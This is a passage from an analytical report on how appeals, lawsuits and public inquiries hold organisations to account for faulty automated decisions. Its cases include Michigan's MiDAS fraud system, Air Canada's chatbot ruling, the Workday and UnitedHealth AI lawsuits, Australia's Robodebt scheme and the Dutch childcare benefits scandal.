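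| Upheld the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Found for the user by default, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre overturned 59% of decisions in cases where it saw the content. Including defaults would raise the rate to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform failed to cooperate. The gap between the two rates is widest for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 of these disputes were eligible, but the centre saw the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in only 35% of those.

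The same caution applies to User Rights, a Berlin body that found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it had to decide 66% of cases about restricted content without the information it needed, and nearly all of those decisions favoured the complainant. In cases with a substantive legal review, it found the platform's decision unjustified 72.1% of the time. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that such bodies are needed, but they are frank about how often platforms ignore these bodies.

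In almost 90% of the TikTok cases that User Rights handled, the final outcome for the content matched its recommendation. The figure was about 13% for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. These percentages include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe cannot calculate a similar rate because platforms don't consistently report what they did in response to its decisions. It sent them more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three groups that campaign against hate speech, and learned of only a handful that were carried out.

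Some users have trouble getting even that far. *Rights without reach* (2025), by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, describes incomplete feedback, complaints without reference numbers and, in some cases, no internal complaint procedure. HateAid tested five platforms with 301 reports of criminal content, 134 internal complaints and 50 out-of-court cases. It chose the reports itself, so the results are better evidence that obstacles exist than of how often ordinary users meet them. The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their global revenue for such failures, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

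### How one appeal can correct thousands of decisions

To appeal, people must know about the decision, understand the reasons for it and be able to afford a challenge. More people appeal when these conditions are met, but each appeal may still correct only one case. An appeal can correct the system only if the appeal body publishes its ruling and the organisation looks for other people the ruling affects.

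A British case about PIP shows how much this last step can add. In July 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that claimants who need encouragement to deal with other people may qualify for extra points if the encouragement has to come from someone trained or experienced in giving it. Timms (2026), the minister for disability, told Parliament that DWP had reviewed 350,000 past cases and paid arrears in 48,000 of them, totalling £270 million. Tribunal hearings overturned about 110,000 initial decisions in five years, so this one ruling helped nearly half as many people.

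But DWP took 14 months to change its guidance and another year to start the review, which ended in November 2025. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026) reports that it also wrote to about 275,000 people who might benefit from a narrower part of the ruling and invited them to get in touch. Only about 4,800, or fewer than 2%, asked for a review. The people it wrote to were less likely to gain, so the low response may not have cost many of them money. But an agency that relies on claimants to answer letters will miss much the same people as one that relies on them to appeal.

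A search of past cases can also find few errors. After a 2016 tribunal decision about help with medical treatment, DWP reviewed 44,000 claims and made fewer than 100 payments. According to UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment (PIP) Update* (2022), DWP checked about 990,000 cases against another ruling, on psychological distress during journeys, and by November 2022 had made around 4,300 payments because of that ruling alone. An agency could limit the cost by reviewing a random sample first and continuing only if it finds enough errors.

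| Condition | PIP | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter that explains how to challenge the decision | A statement of reasons, though platforms often fail to mention out-of-court bodies clearly |
| Understandable reasons | A score for each task, which some claimants found clear and others did not | Required by law, but often inadequate in practice |
| Low cost | No fee, but printing, phone calls and a long wait | Usually free, with an average of 65 days at Appeals Centre Europe |
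| Published rulings | Yes, from the higher courts, and they bind DWP | Some bodies publish decisions, which do not bind platforms |
| Correction of like cases | DWP searched old claims after several rulings | No direct duty to apply a decision to similar posts |

Poor explanations were also the main complaint in Germany, where the regulator received 3,321 submissions in 2025. heise online's *DSA Report* says people complained mainly about badly explained account suspensions and opaque removals.

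Publishing rulings achieves little if an organisation can continue the practice they reject, as the Australian government did when tribunals ruled against debts raised by its Robodebt scheme. The Digital Services Act leaves campaigners to find some of the patterns in disputes. Appeals Centre Europe decides disputes one at a time and makes no general recommendations in its decisions, but the three groups campaigning against hate speech sent it large batches of similar posts. It overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of the cases it could review, and passed examples to the Commission for a report on systemic risks. The groups chose posts they thought broke the rules, so this figure does not measure how much hate speech platforms miss. The batches are still useful for identifying problems to investigate, such as the posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed.

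Automation could make it easier to correct similar cases. DWP's case managers reviewed the old claims by hand, but an agency could re-run automated decisions if it had stored the necessary facts. An old PIP file might lack them, for example by recording that someone needed encouragement but not who gave it.

### When a machine decides the appeal

Delays and costs make it attractive to automate appeals as well. A Verfassungsblog (2024) article argues that European law may allow more of this than it seems to. Article 20 requires staff to supervise decisions on complaints, which could mean overseeing the process as a whole rather than reading each complaint. Software could then do most of the work of deciding complaints about automated decisions.

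The main danger is that the appeal system repeats the original system's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against wrongful refusals, 700 caused by a faulty rule and 300 by isolated errors. If the appeal software uses the same rule but catches 80% of the isolated errors, it corrects 240 refusals. A human reviewer who catches half of each kind corrects 500. But people can share a faulty rule too, as DWP's staff did before the Supreme Court's ruling. A different program with access to new evidence might do better than either the reviewer or the software in this example.

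An agency can apply cheap automated review to everyone, which is a large advantage over any appeal. In the first invented example, a second program could check all 90,000 refusals that nobody challenged, including those of people too ill or tired to complain. But it would have to work from the existing file, so people would still need a way to add facts. An agency could also let software grant appeals but require a person to reject them, much as California does for refusals of medical care.

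A second program under the same management is not a separate forum in Bovens's sense, because the agency is still judging itself. If the second program always produces the same result as the first, the success rate on appeal will fall to zero and the system will look flawless. To check whether it is, the agency would have to have an independent body review a random sample of cases, including some that nobody appealed.

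## What court cases show about organisational liability

An appeal can restore a payment, but it seldom compensates anyone for an eviction that happened while they waited. A lawsuit can compensate them, and it may also prevent later mistakes, because an organisation that must pay for its errors has a reason to avoid them. That reason is weaker when few of the people it harms sue.

### The price of an error

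If a wrong decision costs each victim $1,000, and one victim in fifty sues and wins full compensation, the organisation pays an average of $20 per error. Spending $100 to prevent each error would avoid $1,000 of harm, but an organisation that considers only its own costs will not do it.

A court could correct this by dividing the damages by the chance of being sued. Here that chance is one in 50, so the court would multiply the damages by 50. The alternative is a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

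| How victims are compensated | Victims paid, out of 50 | Payment to each | Average cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lawsuits | 1 | $1,000 | $20 |
| Individual lawsuits with multiplied damages | 1 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Class action in which 40% of victims claim | 20 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Class action that pays everyone | 50 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Multiplied damages are hard to set correctly because no one knows how many victims did not sue. If a court multiplies by 50 when one victim in five sues, the organisation pays $10,000 per error and may abandon a useful system. Courts usually award only what the claimant lost, so class actions matter more in practice. They suit automated decisions because one faulty rule gives thousands of people the same complaint. The table leaves out legal fees and bad publicity, which make errors more expensive for the organisation.

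Making the officer who signed the decision pay would work badly. At $20 per error, an officer who signed 10,000 wrong decisions in a year would expect to owe $200,000. Most officers would refuse to sign or approve everything, and they still couldn't repair the software. The organisation can repair it, but the managers who chose it may lose nothing when the organisation pays.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

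Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $52 million computer system, in October 2013. When the system flagged a claim as possible fraud, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, anyone who failed to return it or chose certain multiple-choice answers was found to have committed fraud. Claimants said the questionnaires went only to online accounts, which many had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

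The agency also averaged wages. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks for which they truthfully claimed benefits.

The well-known 93% error rate comes from an early review of 22,427 cases, of which 20,965 turned out not to be fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The agency later reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reported reversing 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). That makes about 44,000 reversals. Most of the people whose findings were reversed had received money they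 were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. The software had treated a missing reply as evidence of intent.

Investigators did not reliably catch the averaging error. Partway through its review of cases that had involved staff, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that 72% of the reversals concerned averaged wages (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

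Grant Bauserman collected benefits until March 2014. That December, the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested online, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. On 9 September 2015, he sued on behalf of everyone in his position. Three weeks later, after finally reviewing the information he had sent, the agency withdrew the accusation. It later returned his money.

The courts then spent almost seven years deciding whether he could sue. The agency argued that he was too late, because claimants had only six months to act. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months started when the agency took someone's money, not when it accused them. This allowed Bauserman's claim to proceed but excluded everyone whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015, six months before he sued. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of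 the court's seven judges held that people can claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create a right to such damages. The third would have kept an older test, in which courts weigh several factors, and would have refused damages in this case.

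The state settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. In July 2024, 377 potential class members still had to return a signed form to qualify for payment, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024).

The agency had initially estimated that MiDAS affected about 40,000 people. MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that 8,205 people were eligible for the settlement and 3,206 claimed, which is 39% of those eligible and 8% of the agency's initial estimate. After legal fees of about $6.6 million and other costs, $13.2 million remained for the claimants. Their lawyers said everyone would receive more than the agency had taken. People who had suffered hardships such as bankruptcy or eviction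 received an extra $4,131 on average.

The agency's own review, carried out under political pressure, reached more people than the class action and returned about as much money more than six years earlier. By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed, whether or not they had sued. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Congressman Sander Levin had requested the inquiry that produced the 93% figure. The lawsuit added compensation for hardship and a precedent for people the state harms in future.

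### Suing the officials instead

Another group of Michigan claimants sued nineteen agency staff members and three contractors in federal court. The court refused to let the claimants proceed as a class, which left four people with individual claims, and dismissed most of the staff from the case.

Two supervisors remained, including Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had directed the agency. In 2023 the appeals court gave both qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The same court had ruled in 2019 that cutting off someone's current benefits without notice or a hearing would violate such a right, even if a computer did it. But the evidence showed that these four had received notices and the agency took their money months or years later. No earlier case had established that notices like these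 were inadequate. Officials who introduce an unfamiliar procedure have a good chance of immunity because there may be no precedent against it.

The claims against two of the contractors were still pending. Moffett-Massey had lost her post in January 2017, when her superior moved her to "special projects".

State immunity did not protect the agency in Bauserman's case because Michigan does not allow it as a defence to claims that the state violated its own constitution. Damages claims under the federal constitution are much harder to bring. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains that in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the US Supreme Court all but ended those that Congress has not authorised. People harmed by a federal agency's software may therefore have to rely on appeals, court orders to stop the practice, or a statute that lets them sue.

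### Whether paying changes conduct

Michigan's agency stopped using a computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015, a month before Bauserman sued and seven years before the state agreed to pay, so the payout cannot explain the change. A separate federal lawsuit ended in February 2017 with a settlement that included the new practices. Such a settlement can stop an agency from returning to its old methods, which a payment alone does not do.

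The agency has since agreed to another settlement. Fox 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment agency will pay $55M to workers under class-action settlement* describes allegations that it collected money without following the proper process between March 2020 and April 2024. All of these collections came after Bauserman had sued, though most came before anyone was paid from his settlement. The surge in benefit claims during the pandemic partly excuses the agency, but years as a defendant did not keep it from facing a similar accusation.

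One reason may be that individual officers almost never pay when American police lose civil rights cases. The Week's *Police don't pay damages in civil rights cases* reports a finding by Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, that officers contributed $171,300 of the $735 million paid in 9,225 cases between 2006 and 2011, or about two cents in every hundred dollars.

*How Governments Pay* (Schwartz, 2016) studied 100 jurisdictions and found that some police departments pay for lawsuits from their own budgets. The usual assumption had been that cities pay from their general funds, without affecting police finances. Paying from their own budgets affects departments less than it might seem because, according to The Appeal, the money comes from a sum set aside for lawsuits, which the department cannot spend on anything else. If lawsuits cost more than expected, the city finds the rest elsewhere.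 The number of lawsuits therefore doesn't change how much a department can spend on cars or staff. Schwartz told CBS News that payouts are below 1% of the local government's budget in most places.

Michigan's payment worked similarly. The legislature appropriated the $20 million in a supplementary budget (MIRS News' *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022)), so the agency did not have to cut its own spending to pay it.

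Schwartz's research shows that a financial incentive is often missing, but lawsuits may still change conduct. Managers may fear embarrassment, and the evidence in a case can show them what went wrong. Jotwell highlights Schwartz's suggestion that insurers could help. An insurer can charge more to a town that keeps losing cases, or insist on better training before it renews the policy. This works only for governments that buy insurance. Another proposal, in Inquest, would tie the cost of lawsuits to the police budget. Doing the same at a benefits agency would need care, because a smaller budget could leave claimants waiting longer for their money.

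### When a company blames its software, or its customer

A private company pays damages from its own funds, so it has more reason to deny responsibility. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Airline staff later refused the refund because company policy did not allow retroactive applications.

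In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt claimed C$880 from the airline in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

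The tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000, and Moffatt had a decision within 15 months of booking the flight. But the ruling compensated only one customer, and anyone else who got the same advice from the chatbot would have to notice the mistake and bring their own claim. Connecticut has put a similar principle into law. Since October 2026, employers there cannot use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

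Responsibility is harder to assign when one company supplies the software and another uses it. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers manage job applications, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replies that employers make the hiring decisions. The court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday is an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because it was plausible that employers had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing applicants to it (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)).

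This theory could close a gap like the one that worried the EU Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case, where the lender could not explain the credit score and the company that calculated it denied making the decision. It would also put the cost of a faulty tool on the company best able to fix it for every employer at once.

In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action. Unlike a class action, a collective action includes only people who sign up. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard of proof at that stage is low. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims, again without ruling on whether anyone had suffered discrimination.

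More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse permission for wider class actions, which Workday said could cover millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each employer decides whether and how to use them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective. Lin will hear the matter on 9 March 2027.

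The argument about different settings has some merit, because if every employer configures the tool differently, one applicant's experience may reveal little about another's. But if the bias comes from the underlying model, courts would examine the same evidence in thousands of separate trials, and few rejected applicants could afford one. Applicants must also show that the AI scored them, which is difficult to do on their own because Workday and the employers hold the records.

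### An insurer's promise that clinicians decide

A lawsuit from November 2023 accuses UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth of using a program called nH Predict to refuse care to members of Medicare Advantage plans. In February 2025 the court let some of the claims proceed. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, explains that these claims rest on the insurer's own documents, in which it said that clinical staff and physicians would decide what it covered. The patients therefore have to prove only that the insurer broke its promise to them, not that software is worse than a doctor.

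That makes the case easier to win but limits what it could achieve. An insurer that loses could rewrite its documents and carry on, unless a law like California's requires a clinician to decide.

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, and to exchange other evidence only if those patients' claims survived that stage. The judge rejected this plan, partly because it would cause delay. The two sides were still arguing over documents in early 2026, and in May the court reset the timetable for deciding whether the case can become a class action. By August they were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which bars claims that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026),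 the patients' lawyers objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. Almost three years after the case began, no court had decided what part nH Predict played in the refusals.

### Claims too small to bring alone

Class actions matter most when each person's loss is small. If it costs $2,000 to pursue a $1,000 claim, suing alone makes no financial sense, even with a strong case. Companies can often prevent customers from suing together by including an arbitration clause in the contract, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Many of these clauses also forbid group claims.

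In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court upheld a clause that required customers to arbitrate individually and barred class actions. The customers had complained about a charge of $30.22 on a phone advertised as free. In 2018 the Court allowed such clauses in employment contracts too. Some law firms have responded by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, so that the company has to pay a fee for each. This restores some of the pressure of a class action, but only where lawyers can find enough customers with the same complaint.

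A benefits agency has no such contract with its claimants, so it relies more on immunity and short deadlines. Michigan's six-month deadline excluded many people who may not have realised in time that the state had treated them unlawfully. A cheap tribunal, like the one Moffatt used, makes it practical to claim a few hundred dollars.

### Europe's rules for defective software

The EU has made it easier to sue over some kinds of harm from software. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and the previous rules cover older ones. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and companies can't use a contract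 to exclude their liability (Reed Smith).

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that a person does not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, or discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own, which are the usual harms from automated decisions. A person who wrongly loses a benefit, a loan or a job offer could not claim the lost money under it. A patient whose illness got worse because software wrongly refused them treatment might have a claim, but would have to show that a defect in the software was responsible. Liability under the Directive also falls mainly on the manufacturer, and usually not on the agency or insurer that chose to rely on the product.

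A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped more of these people. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to deal with claims that someone was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to hand over technical documents and reduced what claimants had to prove (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would have made simpler.

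The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and confirmed the withdrawal that July (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). In December 2025 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee voted against challenging the decision in court. National law therefore governs these claims (Baker McKenzie, 2026), so a rejected applicant's chance of obtaining the software's documentation depends on the country. Data protection law still gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and that explanation may supply some of the evidence.

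### Harms that leave no court record

Michigan is unusual because the agency re-examined its decisions and published the results. Without that review, the main record of about 44,000 mistaken accusations would be a few lawsuits and a settlement with 3,206 claimants. The court's landmark ruling did not establish what had gone wrong, because the judges had to assume at that stage that Bauserman's account was true, and the state settled before a trial could test it. Lawsuits over Australia's Robodebt scheme also ended in settlements, though a public inquiry later examined how the scheme had come about.

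Most organisations publish nothing comparable. They often settle lawsuits on condition that the claimant keeps the terms secret, and arbitrators seldom publish their decisions. If a company faces few lawsuits over its software, the software may work well, or the people it harms may not know that the company used it to make decisions about them. Cases that reach a ruling are also a poor sample, because lawyers who are paid only if they win choose cases with large losses and clear evidence.

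Successful deterrence is just as hard to see, because an insurer that fixes its software for fear of a class action never appears in a court file. A researcher could look for this effect by comparing employers in Connecticut with those in neighbouring states, before and after Connecticut's new rule. But the comparison would require each employer's selection rates for every group of applicants, and most employers do not have to publish any.

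## What public inquiries found when automated systems failed

A public inquiry can make officials hand over documents and testify, so it can reveal causes of a failure that a settlement may leave hidden. Two major inquiries examined systems with opposite designs. Australia's Robodebt scheme took officials out of most decisions about welfare debts. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials examined the applications a model selected, yet tens of thousands of parents received unjust demands for repayment.

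### How income averaging created false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that someone who loses work gets help straight away. But employers reported earnings to the tax office for a whole year or another stated period. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in that period, much as Michigan's agency averaged wages over a quarter. It then compared the result with what the person had declared.

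Someone might have no work from July to December and truthfully declare no income, then earn $2,000 a fortnight from January to June and claim nothing. Their earnings for the year would be 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, earnings of $1,000 would reduce it by $450. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights without work and raises a debt of $5,850, or $6,435 with a 10% penalty, although the person owes nothing.

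Averaging is accurate for someone whose pay never changes, and officials had occasionally used it before the scheme, usually with the recipient's agreement. The Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the earlier process. Each year officers chose the roughly 20,000 files most likely to involve a large overpayment. They looked for an explanation in the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay details.

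Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly online. At the old rate, this would have taken 43 years. People now had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. If they didn't respond, the system averaged their income. By late January 2017, it had raised debts this way against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

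The department had evidence of the problem before Robodebt started. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. That percentage does not show how large the differences were or how many people would have paid too much, but it was a good reason to investigate further.

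### Warnings from lawyers and front-line staff

The first objections came in late 2014, when lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved it that March. Green recommends democratic approval before a system is adopted, but this offers little protection if officials do not describe the system honestly.

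Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw the effects in individual files. In early 2016 Taylor began telling a supervisor, an internal help desk and then more senior managers that the new process missed information officers needed to calculate a debt. In January 2017 the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor replied that Campbell had been "misled", according to The Canberra Times. The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. The public service union also passed on members' warnings, with little result.

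Staff at Social Services had doubts too. One of them, Kristin Lumley, asked to seek outside legal advice, but her managers refused. They later changed their minds, and in August 2018 a law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the firm but never had the opinion finalised and never acted on it.

These warnings show that people who handle cases can notice a fault that their superiors overlook or ignore, but the staff who noticed this one lacked the power to stop the averaging. The Commission cautioned that the staff who gave evidence might not be typical, so nobody knows how many others noticed.

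Putting a person back into the process did not stop income averaging either. After weeks of news stories about false debts in early 2017, the minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. The department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts in the financial years from 2017 to 2020. Staff could slow the process, but they worked under a policy that treated averaged income as acceptable evidence.

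### Tribunal rulings that the department did not apply to others

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, though the notices did not explain how the department had calculated it. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal, ruled that using averaging to raise debts was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Other members reached similar conclusions.

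The department complied with each ruling by recalculating that person's debt from other evidence, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, but losing there would have drawn attention to the problem. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily use them.

By law, the head of Social Services had to consider relevant tribunal decisions when applying government policy. Social Services and Human Services had also agreed that Human Services would refer decisions that raised significant legal questions, but it did not do so until mid-2018. Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of appeals at Human Services, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

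According to Carney in *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), the tribunal corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. The tribunal identified the error correctly, but each ruling bound the department only in that case.

### What officials told the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the scheme in January 2017, including whether it was lawful. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which said the government could rely on averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. Officials sent the Ombudsman this opinion and withheld the one from 2014.

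The Ombudsman's staff then learned from another document that Social Services had once thought the plan needed new legislation, and they asked for an explanation. Officials handed over the 2014 advice and said Human Services had since changed the process to address the concern. The Commission found that this explanation was false.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many problems with the online system but concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials later cited this independent review as proof that the scheme was lawful, which made the scheme harder to challenge.

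The deception does not entirely excuse the Ombudsman. By March 2017 the office had both legal opinions and could see that they conflicted, but it decided not to question the scheme's legality in the report. It had also accepted considerable input from staff of the department it was investigating.

Two years later, the Ombudsman's draft of a follow-up report included a section on legality. Renée Leon, who by then headed Human Services, objected that the section might influence a pending court case and wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the section on 13 March 2019. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised that the claimant in that case had good prospects of winning, but Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman.

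Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help with the scheme's problems. PwC had almost finished a critical report, but the Commission found that Campbell decided it should not be completed and delivered. Like the factories in Gujarat that chose their own auditors, the department could influence the findings of the people it paid.

### The lawsuits that ended the scheme

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Human Services recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, rather than defend averaging in court. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, sued in June.

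The lawsuits forced the government to ask the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, whether averaging was lawful. The department took five months to prepare and send the question. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. It then settled with Amato, and as part of the settlement the court declared that averaged income alone could not prove a debt.

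The prospect of a contested trial was enough on its own to bring about the change, because a loss in the Federal Court would have been public and would have applied to the whole scheme. But the change came roughly five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after Carney's ruling.

### The Royal Commission and the compensation

The Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had colluded to hide its lack of a legal basis. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, and was confident that there had been other such deaths. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the Commission estimated that the scheme had cost a net A$565 million.

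Two recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal directly with automated decisions, and neither would require a person to decide each case. In Recommendation 17.1, the commission asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and access for independent experts to the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it asks the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

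Other recommendations aimed to repair the institutions that had failed, for example by publishing important first-level tribunal decisions, obliging agencies to help the Ombudsman, and giving front-line staff better ways to report problems. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, though its later aged care programme did not follow all of them.

Identifying the individuals responsible took even longer. SBS News reports that a taskforce found 12 breaches of the public service's code of conduct by Campbell, 13 by Leon, and others by ten officials it did not name. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people, including Morrison and Campbell. It found serious corrupt conduct by Mark Withnell, who had misled Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson, who had misled the Ombudsman in 2017, but none by the other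 four. The Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made could not be used in a criminal trial.

According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government announced refunds in 2020, and a class action settlement added about A$112 million in 2021.

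The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Two members of the class action sought to reopen the settlement. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the earlier sum, plus up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. The court approved the agreement in June 2026.

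People who paid more than they owed can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them, and anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. The last payments may not arrive until July 2028. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered. That is equivalent to 29% of the people with unlawful debts, so most people with those debts will probably receive nothing from this settlement, as happened in Michigan.

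### Officials and a risk model in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax service pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents must later be able to prove what their childcare cost and that they paid their own share. The service used a risk model to score how likely each application was to be inaccurate, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

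Officials reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores, but the system did not show why a score was high, so they had to look for the reason themselves. A reviewer can easily mistake an ordinary gap in the paperwork for the cause of the high score. Reviewers also could not tell from one file that the model was using nationality as a risk factor.

Families also came under suspicion without the model, as when the tax service stopped payments to groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. In both kinds of case, much of the damage came from a rule under which the service demanded the whole year's benefit back if parents could not prove that they had paid all of their share.

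Suppose a family pays €12,000 a year for childcare and receives €10,000 in benefit, but can prove only €11,500 of the cost. If the benefit were reduced in proportion, they would be entitled to €9,583 and owe €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would have owed the full €10,000.

Appealing usually did not help parents, because the courts upheld the rule. The Dutch Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held for years that the law left the tax service no choice. In October 2019, with the legislation unchanged, it reversed its position and ruled that the service could consider what parents had paid and whether the demand was proportionate. By upholding the rule for years, the court had contributed to the problem, unlike the Australian tribunals, which had recognised the error in the cases before them.

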